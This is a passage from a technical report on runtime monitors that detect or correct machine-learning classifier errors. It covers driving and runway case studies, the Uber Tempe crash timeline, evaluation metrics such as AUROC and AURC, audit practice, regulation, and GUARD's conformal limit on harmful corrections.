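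He and colleagues used a flight simulator to choose a limit for the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. The runs started from a range of positions and headings. Almost all of them exceeded 30 feet, about half exceeded 40 feet, and none exceeded 50 feet. A tight limit would therefore start the fallback on nearly every trip, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway before the fallback started.

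### FAME: detecting failures in simulated driving

Yang and Wang's system, FAME, turns written safety requirements into runtime monitors. They tested it in a driving simulator on a network that detects pedestrians. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network used.

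In 100 runs made difficult by rain, fog, glare and obstacles, the network broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble. Yang and Wang call these silent failures. The monitor caught 29 of them. In the other two, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects the network had recognised as pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

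The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because Yang and Wang used the monitor's own rule to decide what counted as a failure. In one of the 29 flagged cases, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the network kept detecting the pedestrian. Under the definitions this report uses for other monitors, that flag was a false alarm. In another case, glare made the network miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, which is the kind of error a monitor should catch.

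Yang and Wang don't report how many false alarms occurred in the difficult runs, where false alarms are most likely. Even for the ordinary runs, zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or one run in 28. That rate would be too high if each false alarm made a car brake hard on a clear road.

The framework offers three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe response brings the system to a state of minimal risk, for example through a controlled stop. A fail-operational response switches to a backup that keeps the system running, and a fail-degraded response keeps it running more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. The experiment measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether any of these responses would have prevented a collision.

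### When there is nothing safe to switch to

Withholding an answer moves the decision to another part of the system, and is safe only if that part has a safe option. A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop, but one about to land can't. If its runway detector gives no answer, the pilots or another instrument must guide it, or it must abandon the landing and climb away.

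Dario and colleagues' tests on artificially degraded images show how often a landing system might face this situation. With moderate blur, the monitor that checked image properties rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had processed correctly. With the lightest random noise, it rejected 99.8%. It let no errors through in either test, but only because it rejected almost every image. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor that read values near the network's output caught fewer than 6% of those errors.

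Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to find the runway. They already assume sensors such as satellite navigation for their position check, and these might provide one. But fog or a badly focused camera would probably affect a whole approach, so the system could go without an answer for many images in a row. The researchers evaluated each image separately and didn't measure how long such gaps would last.

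### One second without braking

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber was concerned about false alarms, so its policy was for the system to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

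| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label changes to "bicycle", fully in the path; steering around her is no longer possible and the one-second delay begins |
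| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car covered about 19 metres during the one-second delay. Uber had also limited how sharply the system could brake, and by 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. Without the delay, the system would have sounded the alert a second earlier but still not braked at full force.

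The car had time to stop when its radar first detected the woman. At 44 mph and the system's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², a car stops in about 2.8 seconds once the brakes are fully on. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time her label changed, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. A monitor that compared successive labels could have flagged the problem several seconds before impact, and slowing down then would have been a much milder response than an emergency stop.

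Uber relied mainly on the operator to intervene in an emergency. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Like the radiologists whose AI gave no warning, she was supposed to notice a problem without an alert from the system.

The car also had a fallback, an automatic emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber changed its own system to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

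## How is a monitor tested before and during use?

To test a monitor, a developer needs labelled examples of the base classifier's mistakes. The labelled training set provides few of these, because a network makes few mistakes on images it has learned from. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images (about 0.25%), compared with about 6.3% of new images.

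The 127 errors also represent later errors poorly. Guérin and colleagues mapped the training images, placing similar ones close together. Correctly classified images formed compact clusters, while misclassified ones tended to be outliers. In use, a classifier also misclassifies inputs that look ordinary, such as a dog whose activations resemble a typical cat's. A monitor that has learned only from outliers may miss these errors.

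Held-out images, which the classifier didn't train on, show its errors more realistically but may contain too few of them. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) tried training its error detector, ConfidNet, on such images. On handwritten digits, ConfidNet's error-detection score fell from 57% to 33%. The classifier was so accurate that the small held-out set contained no more errors than the training set. On a harder task, where the classifier was right only 66% of the time, the score rose from 73.7% to 73.9%. Holding out more images would supply more errors but leave the classifier fewer images to learn from.

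### Keeping the data apart

A developer needs separate labelled data for building the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it. Gogulapati divided 60,000 images like this:

| Images | Errors | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45,000 | Not reported | Train the base classifier |
| 2,000 | About 121 | Choose the best version of the classifier |
| 1,000 | 69 | Calculate typical activations for each class |
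| 1,000 | 76 | Learn how to combine the monitor's signals |
| 1,000 | 81 | Set the threshold (the calibration set) |
| 10,000 | 708 | Test the result |

The pottery corrector lacked this separation, so its thresholds may have looked safer than they were. Choosing the threshold on the test set causes a similar problem, because the threshold that performs best there may do so partly by luck.

Leaks between these sets can be hard to notice. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of errors in language models' answers to maths problems, lists several of its own. One of the detector's inputs was the number of steps in the reference solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Including this input had raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.791.

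Similar inputs also have to go in the same part of a data split. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway, because two pictures of the same runway are so alike that a network could do well on one by memorizing the other.

The number of errors in a set limits how precisely a developer can measure the share a monitor catches. If a monitor catches 60% of 81 errors, the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way. With 708 errors, it is about 4 points.

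### Six measures from ten predictions

Suppose a monitor ranks ten predictions from most to least suspicious and flags the top four. Three of the ten are wrong.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Flagged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

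The next table shows the usual measures for this example and for Gogulapati's maximum-softmax monitor when it flags the 1,000 most suspicious of the 10,000 test predictions.

| Measure | Calculation | Ten predictions | Gogulapati's monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error detection rate | Flagged errors / all errors | 2/3 = 67% | 425/708 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate | Flagged right answers / all right answers | 2/7 = 29% | 575/9,292 = 6.2% |
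| Flag precision | Flagged errors / all flags | 2/4 = 50% | 425/1,000 = 42.5% |
| F1 | 2 × flagged errors / (all flags + all errors) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 850/1,708 = 0.50 |
| AUROC | Share of wrong–right pairs in the correct order | 17/21 = 0.81 | 0.923 |
| AURC | Average risk over all levels of coverage | 0.128 | 0.0086 |

The first four measures depend on the threshold, and the last two summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the error detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right prediction in which the wrong one ranks higher. The example has 3 wrong and 7 right predictions, which form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The error at rank 1 is above all seven right predictions, the error at rank 3 is above six, and the error at rank 6 is above four. The wrong prediction therefore ranks higher in 17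 pairs, and the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better. To calculate it, we accept predictions one at a time, from least to most suspicious, and record the risk, which is the error rate among those accepted so far. The risk stays at 0 for the first four predictions, which are right. The fifth is wrong, so the risk rises to 1/5, and the remaining values are 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The average of the ten values is 0.128. A perfect ranking would give 0.065 rather than 0, because we would still accept the three errors at the end.

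### Rare errors and the choice of positive class

Unlike AUROC, flag precision depends on how common errors are. If Gogulapati's monitor kept its detection rate of 60% and its false-alarm rate of 6.2% while the base classifier became more accurate, the share of flags that were real errors would fall.

| Errors per 10,000 predictions | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
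| 708 | 425 | 575 | 42.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 613 | 9% |
| 10 | 6 | 618 | 1% |

The AUROC could be 0.923 in all three rows. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason in tasks where the share of false positives must be controlled. Swapping flagged labels is such a task, because it raises accuracy only if more than half the flags are correct.

F1 depends on which outcome counts as positive. With errors as the positives, as in the table above, Gogulapati's monitor scores 0.50. With correct answers as the positives, the same 10,000 verdicts score 0.95, slightly below the 0.96 that a monitor would score if it never flagged anything.

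Published work follows both conventions. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), for example, counts familiar inputs as positives when it measures how well a score detects unfamiliar ones. F1 and precision therefore mean little unless the paper states which class is positive and how common it is. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions?

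Many researchers test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with images from another source and checking whether it can tell them apart. Guérin and colleagues (2022) give several reasons to test instead whether the monitor rejects the classifier's wrong predictions.

Nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unfamiliar to a classifier. In one experiment, brightening test images in three steps lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images were clearly different from the training data after the first step, but the network still classified most of them correctly. It is much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, and a developer with labelled data can check this directly.

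Guérin and colleagues also measured how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They knew which images came from which source, so they could simulate the detector's output without building it. They did this for two network designs and 27 combinations of datasets. When the unfamiliar images belonged to unknown classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, all of them on ordinary images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many altered images that the networks had classified correctly.

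The 7% probably understates the problem for most deployed systems, because unfamiliar images made up a large share of these tests. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of ordinary images wrong. If it receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from unknown classes, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With the same 10,000 ordinary images but only 100 from unknown classes, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

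The older kind of test is still in use. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that a developer can check a correctness monitor by testing whether it flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. The image-property monitor in the runway experiment would do well on such a test if the alteration were heavy fog, even though it raised many false alarms.

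A test should include both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, because a deployed classifier may well receive both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint test with two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for the chance of an error. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. Adding the unfamiliarity score helped noticeably when the new images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

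Their main measure gives two scores an advantage over one. It reports the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data, and a pair can always match a single threshold by setting the second so low that everything passes. Two scores therefore can't do worse than one by this measure, although they could when a developer has to choose both thresholds in advance.

### Problems with summary scores

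Researchers have also disagreed about which single number best summarizes a monitor's performance. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that AUROC ignores the base classifier's accuracy. Some methods for estimating confidence change how the classifier trains. If such a method makes the classifier less accurate, the extra errors may be easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. Monitors that leave the classifier unchanged can't cause this problem, but it is a reason not to compare AUROC figures from papers that used different classifiers. The paper recommends AURC, which takes accuracy into account.

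Two years later, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) found that AURC gives too much weight to errors on the most trusted predictions. With 10,000 predictions, an error on the most trusted one adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors got the better AURC, because the other method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

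Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the new curve is

(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

For Gogulapati's monitor, the new measure is 0.077 × 0.929 × 0.071 + 0.0025, or about 0.0076. Averaged over all thresholds, 0.76% of inputs are errors that the system accepts. A random ranking would give 3.5% and a perfect one 0.25%. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods by the new measure instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. A developer who is especially worried about confident errors might still prefer AURC's weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

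Even a sound summary metric can fail to show how a monitor performs at the threshold a system will use. Gogulapati's test of adding a distance signal to softmax and entropy shows how much the threshold matters.

| Predictions accepted | Errors accepted without distance | Errors accepted with distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 99 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 282 | 286 |

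Using the distance signal would let through four times as many errors in a system that accepts only half its predictions, but would barely change the number of errors in one that accepts 90%.

Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. Adding distance lowered AUROC by between 0.035 and 0.049 in 95% of the samples, while the differences between softmax and entropy could easily have been zero. Resampling doesn't show whether the result would hold if the classifier were trained again, which can matter a great deal. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for its detector, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

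Shin and Kim's results suggest that a more complicated detector will add little if the softmax score already performs well on ordinary validation data, so a developer can measure that first.

### Testing the whole system

None of these measures takes account of what the system does after a flag. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three measures that Dario and colleagues later used for runway detection. In their general form, they compare the same system with the monitor, without it and with a classifier that makes no mistakes:

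- Safety gain is the safety with the monitor minus the safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety with a perfect classifier minus the safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the progress on the task without the monitor minus the progress with it.

The developer has to define "safety" and "progress". If all missed errors are equally unsafe and all false alarms are equally harmful, the measures equal the shares of inputs described earlier. For Gogulapati's monitor, these are 4.25%, 2.83% and 5.75%. Dividing the safety gain (4.25%) by the classifier's error rate (7.08%) gives the monitor's error detection rate of 60%.

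Using other definitions can completely change how a monitor is judged. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. A monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly.

In a test by Guerin and colleagues, the monitor caught about 76% of the pedestrian detector's errors when scored frame by frame, with an availability cost of only 6.5%. When they scored the effect on the car instead, the monitor prevented about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The results differ because a single false alarm ended the drive. They assumed that the car stopped instantly and never restarted, so a real system might lose less driving time but would also prevent fewer accidents.

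They found a similar gap for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor rejected about 80% of the dangerous sites that the drone proposed, but reduced the danger of the final landings by only about a third. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no better option than to open a parachute where it was. Simulation makes such tests practical because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, a developer can replay the same scenario with and without the monitor.

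### Counting what label swaps do

Testing a monitor that replaces labels requires separate counts of the wrong labels it corrects, the correct labels it makes wrong, and the wrong labels it replaces with other wrong labels. The net change in accuracy isn't enough, as the prostate results for the superclass flip showed.

The counts should also show the direction of each change. Suppose a monitor for a skin-lesion classifier with several benign and malignant types makes these swaps:

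| Change of label | Repairs | Damage | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant to benign | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Benign to malignant | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The number of correct answers rises by 65 − 22 = 43. The monitor finds 15 cancers that the classifier had called benign, but it also relabels as benign 12 that the classifier had identified correctly. Comparing the total of missed cancers before and after would show three fewer misses but not the 12 new ones. The eight wrong-to-wrong swaps in the first row also need to be counted by true class, because the new label is a milder mistake than the old one if the lesion is benign, but a more dangerous one if it is malignant.

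Neither AUROC nor AURC measures any of this. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes more serious errors, because AURC depends only on which answers are right or wrong.

McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of answers to the same questions, can show whether repairs outnumber damage by more than chance would explain. It treats each change as a coin toss between repair and damage. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for 65 repairs and 22 cases of damage. SelfChecker had an estimated 97 repairs and 91 cases of damage on Fashion-MNIST, and a split at least that uneven would occur about seven times in ten if repairs and damage were equally likely.

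*Detection Is Not Enough* identifies two further testing mistakes. Some researchers count an answer as right if either the original or the replacement is right. In the example above, that would credit all 65 repairs and ignore the right answers that were replaced with wrong ones. No deployed system could match that score without a perfect way of choosing between the two answers. The other mistake is to test the correction step with better information than it will have in use. In that study, a symbolic program diagnosed the errors in the training data and was nearly always right, but a classifier diagnosed them in the test and was right only 59% of the time.

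### Silent trials and delayed labels

Before letting a monitor act, a developer can run a silent trial, in which the monitor processes real inputs and records what it would have done without affecting the system. The developer can then measure how often the monitor flags inputs and how long it takes. Once true labels arrive, the developer can also count the errors that swapping outputs would have repaired and measure the damage it would have caused. A silent trial can't show how people would respond to the alarms or whether a fallback would work.

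True labels may arrive late or not at all. A biopsy takes days, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Naveed and colleagues found that developers often watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. A change in the flag rate can also give an early warning. If the detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed, then

error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

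For Gogulapati's monitor, a flag rate of 10% corresponds to an error rate of 7.1%, and a rise in the flag rate to 15% would suggest an error rate of about 16%. But a distribution shift can also change the detection and false-alarm rates, as fog did for the runway monitor.

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) shows that accuracy estimates made without labels can be badly wrong. On images deliberately altered to cause errors, a classifier's average maximum softmax value suggested an accuracy of 79%. Labelling random samples of 10% of the images gave estimates between 34% and 41%. The paper's method, a small network that takes the softmax values as input and is trained on labels for 1% of the images, estimated 39%.

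### Auditing the cases that raise no flag

Only a check of unflagged cases can reveal the errors a monitor misses, but people naturally check the flagged ones. Labels that come from routine work may not reveal these errors either. For example, if doctors mostly biopsy lesions that the system classifies as malignant, the hospital will seldom learn about cancers that the system classifies as benign.

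In an audit, an expert labels a random sample of unflagged predictions. Gogulapati's monitor left 9,000 predictions unflagged, and 283 of them were wrong. An auditor who checked 300 at random would find about nine errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of 1.4% to 5.6%, or between about 120 and 510 missed errors, so the monitor's detection rate could be between 46% and 77%.

Small audits of overall accuracy are just as imprecise. Shao and colleagues repeated a random audit of a CIFAR-10 classifier 100 times. Labelling 1% of the images gave accuracy estimates from 88.8% to 98.5%, and labelling 10% narrowed the range to 92.1% to 95.2%. Checking more cases from just below the threshold would find more errors for the same effort, but the auditor would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

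Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping logs so that developers can investigate failures the monitor missed, and recalibrating the monitor regularly. Developers can't fairly test a threshold on the same cases they used to reset it, so each recalibration needs some newly labeled cases. If the monitor swaps labels, the log should also keep the original ones, because developers need them to count how often the monitor replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

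Developers also need to measure the time per input on the hardware they will use. Gogulapati's classifier took 0.268 milliseconds per image, and the combined suspicion score added only 0.008 milliseconds. For a car or a robot, the longest delay matters more than the average, which can be misleading if the monitor does extra work after a flag. SelfChecker++, for example, regenerates each flagged image, so a run of flags could delay a system that is fast on average.

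### What the rules ask for

Current rules call for developers to plan and document tests but let them choose most of the measures. Under the FDA's nonbinding August 2025 guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI, a manufacturer's plan should describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The testing part covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance against acceptance criteria and release updates. A manufacturer could use such a plan for regular changes to a monitor's threshold.

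The EU AI Act places its main testing duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance (Article 9) and state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions (Article 15). The system must keep automatic logs (Article 12), and the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life (Article 72). If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications (Article 43), which could cover changes to a monitor that learns from its mistakes.

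None of these articles sets a minimum error detection rate or requires separate counts of the wrong labels a monitor corrects and the correct labels it makes wrong. A provider could comply by reporting only overall accuracy, which would reveal neither the detection rate nor these counts.

The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work, such as the permitted range of positions and weather. Dario and colleagues report that the agency also stresses detecting unfamiliar inputs during use. Only 64% of the training images in a public runway dataset fell within the range of positions and angles they had specified, and they removed the rest before training. They test the monitor that reads the network's own values by whether it catches wrong predictions,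 as Guérin and colleagues recommend. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could still miss errors on familiar ones, so an aircraft developer needs to test how well it detects both.

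## Can the rate of harmful corrections be limited in advance?

A developer can set a monitor's threshold so that harmful corrections stay, on average, below a chosen rate. Pham Cong and colleagues do this in GUARD, their method for classifiers that must work with some inputs missing. Because GUARD changes answers, its limit applies to changes that make them worse. The pottery corrector only withheld answers, and its bound applied to the errors it let through.

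### How much a correction can achieve

A correction that uses the same inputs as the classifier can remove only the Bayes gap, which is the difference between the classifier's probabilities and the best possible ones given those inputs. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of photograph show cats and the rest show dogs. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 0.2, and one that gives it 0.7 has no gap. Both label all of these photographs "cat" and are wrong on 30% of them, but a correction can improve only the first classifier's probabilities.

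Pham Cong and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. They varied how ambiguous the data were and how far the classifier's probabilities were from the true ones, balancing the two so that every classifier was about 65% accurate. They applied the same correction method to each. The table shows three of these classifiers.

| Main source of error | Accuracy before | Mean squared Bayes gap | Gain in accuracy |
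| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong probabilities | 64% | 0.39 | 11 points |
| Both | 65% | 0.23 | 5 points |
| Ambiguous data | 65% | 0.00 | None |

In a larger run with 12 settings, the gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the gap. On real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, so a developer has to test the correction on labelled cases to measure its effect on accuracy.

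### Proposing a correction and scoring it

GUARD needs labelled data from the conditions in which it will run, split into three parts. The first part supplies the similar examples, between 3 and 50 for each new input, whose labels GUARD blends with the classifier's output:

new probabilities = (1 − β) × classifier's probabilities + β × share of each label among the examples

The classifier labelled the dog photograph "cat", with 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit. If seven of the ten most similar examples are dogs, two are cats and one is a rabbit, then with β = 0.5 cat falls to 0.435, dog rises to 0.47 and rabbit rises to 0.095, so the proposed label is "dog".

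GUARD uses the second part of the data to choose β and to train the model that scores each proposal. The score estimates whether the correction will reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the true class. The correction lowers the loss from 1.43 to 0.76 if the photograph shows a dog, but raises it from 0.40 to 0.83 if it shows a cat. The scoring model has no access to the true class, so it uses five features, including the classifier's confidence and how much its probabilities differ from the examples' labels.

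Pham Cong and colleagues call a correction harmful if it raises the loss by more than 0.05. This is broader than damage, in which a correct label becomes wrong. For example, lowering the probability of a correct "cat" label from 0.67 to 0.60 raises the loss by 0.11, so the correction is harmful even though the label is still "cat".

When labels for the comparison examples are scarce, GUARD can instead use the classifier's own predictions for those examples, made when all the inputs were available. On a video sentiment task, this gained 3.6 points of accuracy with 480 labels, more than the 2.9 points that ordinary labels gained with all 3,483. It works badly if the classifier is weak even with more inputs. On a task that recognises activities from body sensors, the classifier was only 61% accurate with those inputs, and the gain fell from 17.8 points to 5.6.

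### Setting the threshold

GUARD uses the third part of the data, the calibration set, to choose the score threshold for applying a correction. The rule for choosing it comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The rule relies on harmful corrections never increasing as the threshold rises, which holds here because a higher threshold can only remove corrections.

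Suppose n calibration cases and one new case are all drawn in the same way, so the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If we knew every true label, we could pick the loosest threshold at which no more than a share α of the n + 1 cases received a harmful correction. The chance that the new case received a harmful correction would then be at most α.

We don't know the new case's label, so the rule assumes the worst and counts it as harmed. This can only make the threshold stricter, and the limit still holds. If k calibration cases receive a harmful correction, the threshold is acceptable when

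(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 25.05, so up to 24 harmful corrections are allowed. In this invented example, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.7:

| Threshold | Corrections made | Harmful | (k + 1) / 501 | Harmful share of corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 110 | 24 | 5.0% | 22% |
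| 0.6 | 170 | 41 | 8.4% | 24% |

At a 5% limit, the rule allows no corrections with fewer than 19 cases, because 1 / (n + 1) is above 5%. With 19 cases, it allows corrections only if none of the 19 is harmful, but GUARD's code makes no corrections even then.

The limit holds even if the score is poor, as long as the developer fixes the score before looking at the calibration set. A poor score only makes the corrections less useful. GUARD then uses the second part of the data again to raise the threshold if the lowest-scoring corrections add little. This can't break the limit, because it only removes corrections.

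The rule also works for other definitions of harm. A developer who cares only about labels could count damage instead of increases in loss.

### Results with missing inputs

Pham Cong and colleagues tested GUARD on nine combinations of classifier and dataset, grouped into seven tasks. They set the harm limit at 20% and removed inputs such as ECG leads, electrodes or a video's soundtrack. The table compares GUARD with applying the same correction to every prediction. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and harm is a share of all inputs.

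| Task | Gain, correcting everything | Harm | Gain, GUARD | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment in videos | 6.7 | 33.1% | 5.1 | 10.6% |
| Emotion in conversations | 1.0 | 31.5% | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| Activity from body sensors | 18.3 | 27.9% | 17.8 | 16.9% |
| Events in videos | 8.4 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 17.8% |
| Gestures from muscle signals | 9.2 | 12.5% | 9.2 | 7.2% |
| Heart diagnosis | 17.0 | 23.9% | 16.5 | 15.0% |
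| Whether a drug binds to a protein | 8.5 | 27.5% | 8.4 | 15.0% |

Correcting everything exceeded the limit on harmful corrections on six of the seven tasks. GUARD stayed within the limit on all seven and kept at least three-quarters of the gain. The extra tightening accounts for part of this result, since the rate of harmful corrections was between 12.5% and 20.2% with the conformal threshold alone.

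When Pham Cong and colleagues replaced the learned score with random numbers, the rate of harmful corrections stayed at or very near the limit, as the theory predicts. The gain fell from 5.1 points to 2.9 on sentiment and from 8.4 to 5.2 on events in videos.

GUARD helped most where missing inputs had greatly worsened the classifier's performance. With only two of the twelve ECG leads available, it raised the heart model's average AUROC across diagnoses from 0.578 to 0.826. With eleven leads, the average fell from 0.919 to 0.918.

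The researchers also ran GUARD with nothing missing on five of the tasks, which is closer to how most classifiers operate. Gesture recognition improved from 81.7% to 83.9%, and the other four barely changed. On events in videos, GUARD met the harm limit but did not improve accuracy. It applied corrections to 85% of the predictions and harmed 16.9% of them, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 71.8%.

### Harm among the corrections made

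The next table shows how GUARD's corrections changed the labels and how many corrections were harmful. For heart diagnosis, where one recording can have several diagnoses, the repair and damage figures count individual labels.

| Task | Repaired, share of all inputs | Damaged, share of all inputs | Harmful share of corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 9.0% | 4.0% | 32% |
| Emotion | 3.0% | 2.2% | 29% |
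| Activity | 23.8% | 6.0% | 26% |
| Events | 11.5% | 3.1% | 29% |
| Gestures | 10.4% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Heart diagnosis | 22.9% | 6.4% | 19% |
| Drug binding | 13.8% | 5.4% | 24% |

GUARD fixed more errors than it introduced on every task, by 1.4 to 1 on emotion and 8 to 1 on gestures. It met its 20% limit on harmful corrections, but that limit is a share of all inputs, including those GUARD leaves alone. Between 17% and 32% of the corrections themselves were harmful. On sentiment, GUARD corrected about 33% of inputs and harmed 10.6%, so about 32% of its corrections were harmful. A system that corrects fewer than 20% of its inputs could meet a 20% limit even if every correction were harmful.

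Some of this harm is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a set of photographs, but only 70% of them show cats. The ideal correction lowers the probability to 0.7. This raises the loss by 0.25 on the photographs that do show cats, so a perfect correction is "harmful" 70% of the time. It lowers the loss by 1.10 on the other 30%, so the average loss falls by 0.15. The predicted label stays "cat" for every photograph. A high rate of harm is therefore less alarming than an equally high rate of damage.

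Limiting damage doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the earlier example, swapping every flagged label damaged 1.8% of predictions, well within a 5% limit, but accuracy still fell when the swap repaired only a quarter of the flagged errors.

A third way to measure damage is as a share of the answers that were right to begin with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of language models that revise their own answers, uses this measure to show why accurate systems gain less from correction:

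change in accuracy = share wrong × share of those repaired − share right × share of those damaged

The activity classifier was right about 59% of the time before correction. GUARD fixed about 58% of its wrong answers and made about 10% of its right ones wrong. If those rates stayed the same for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 3 percentage points, because GUARD would have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to change.

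### Limiting harm among corrections

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines two limits on harm for systems that decide which predictions to trust. One limits harm over all inputs, and the other limits harm per accepted case. Bai and Jin recommend the first when total harm must stay below a fixed amount, and the second when each accepted case should carry a low risk. The same distinction applies to corrections. A hospital that wants doctors to rely on corrected diagnoses probably needs the second limit.

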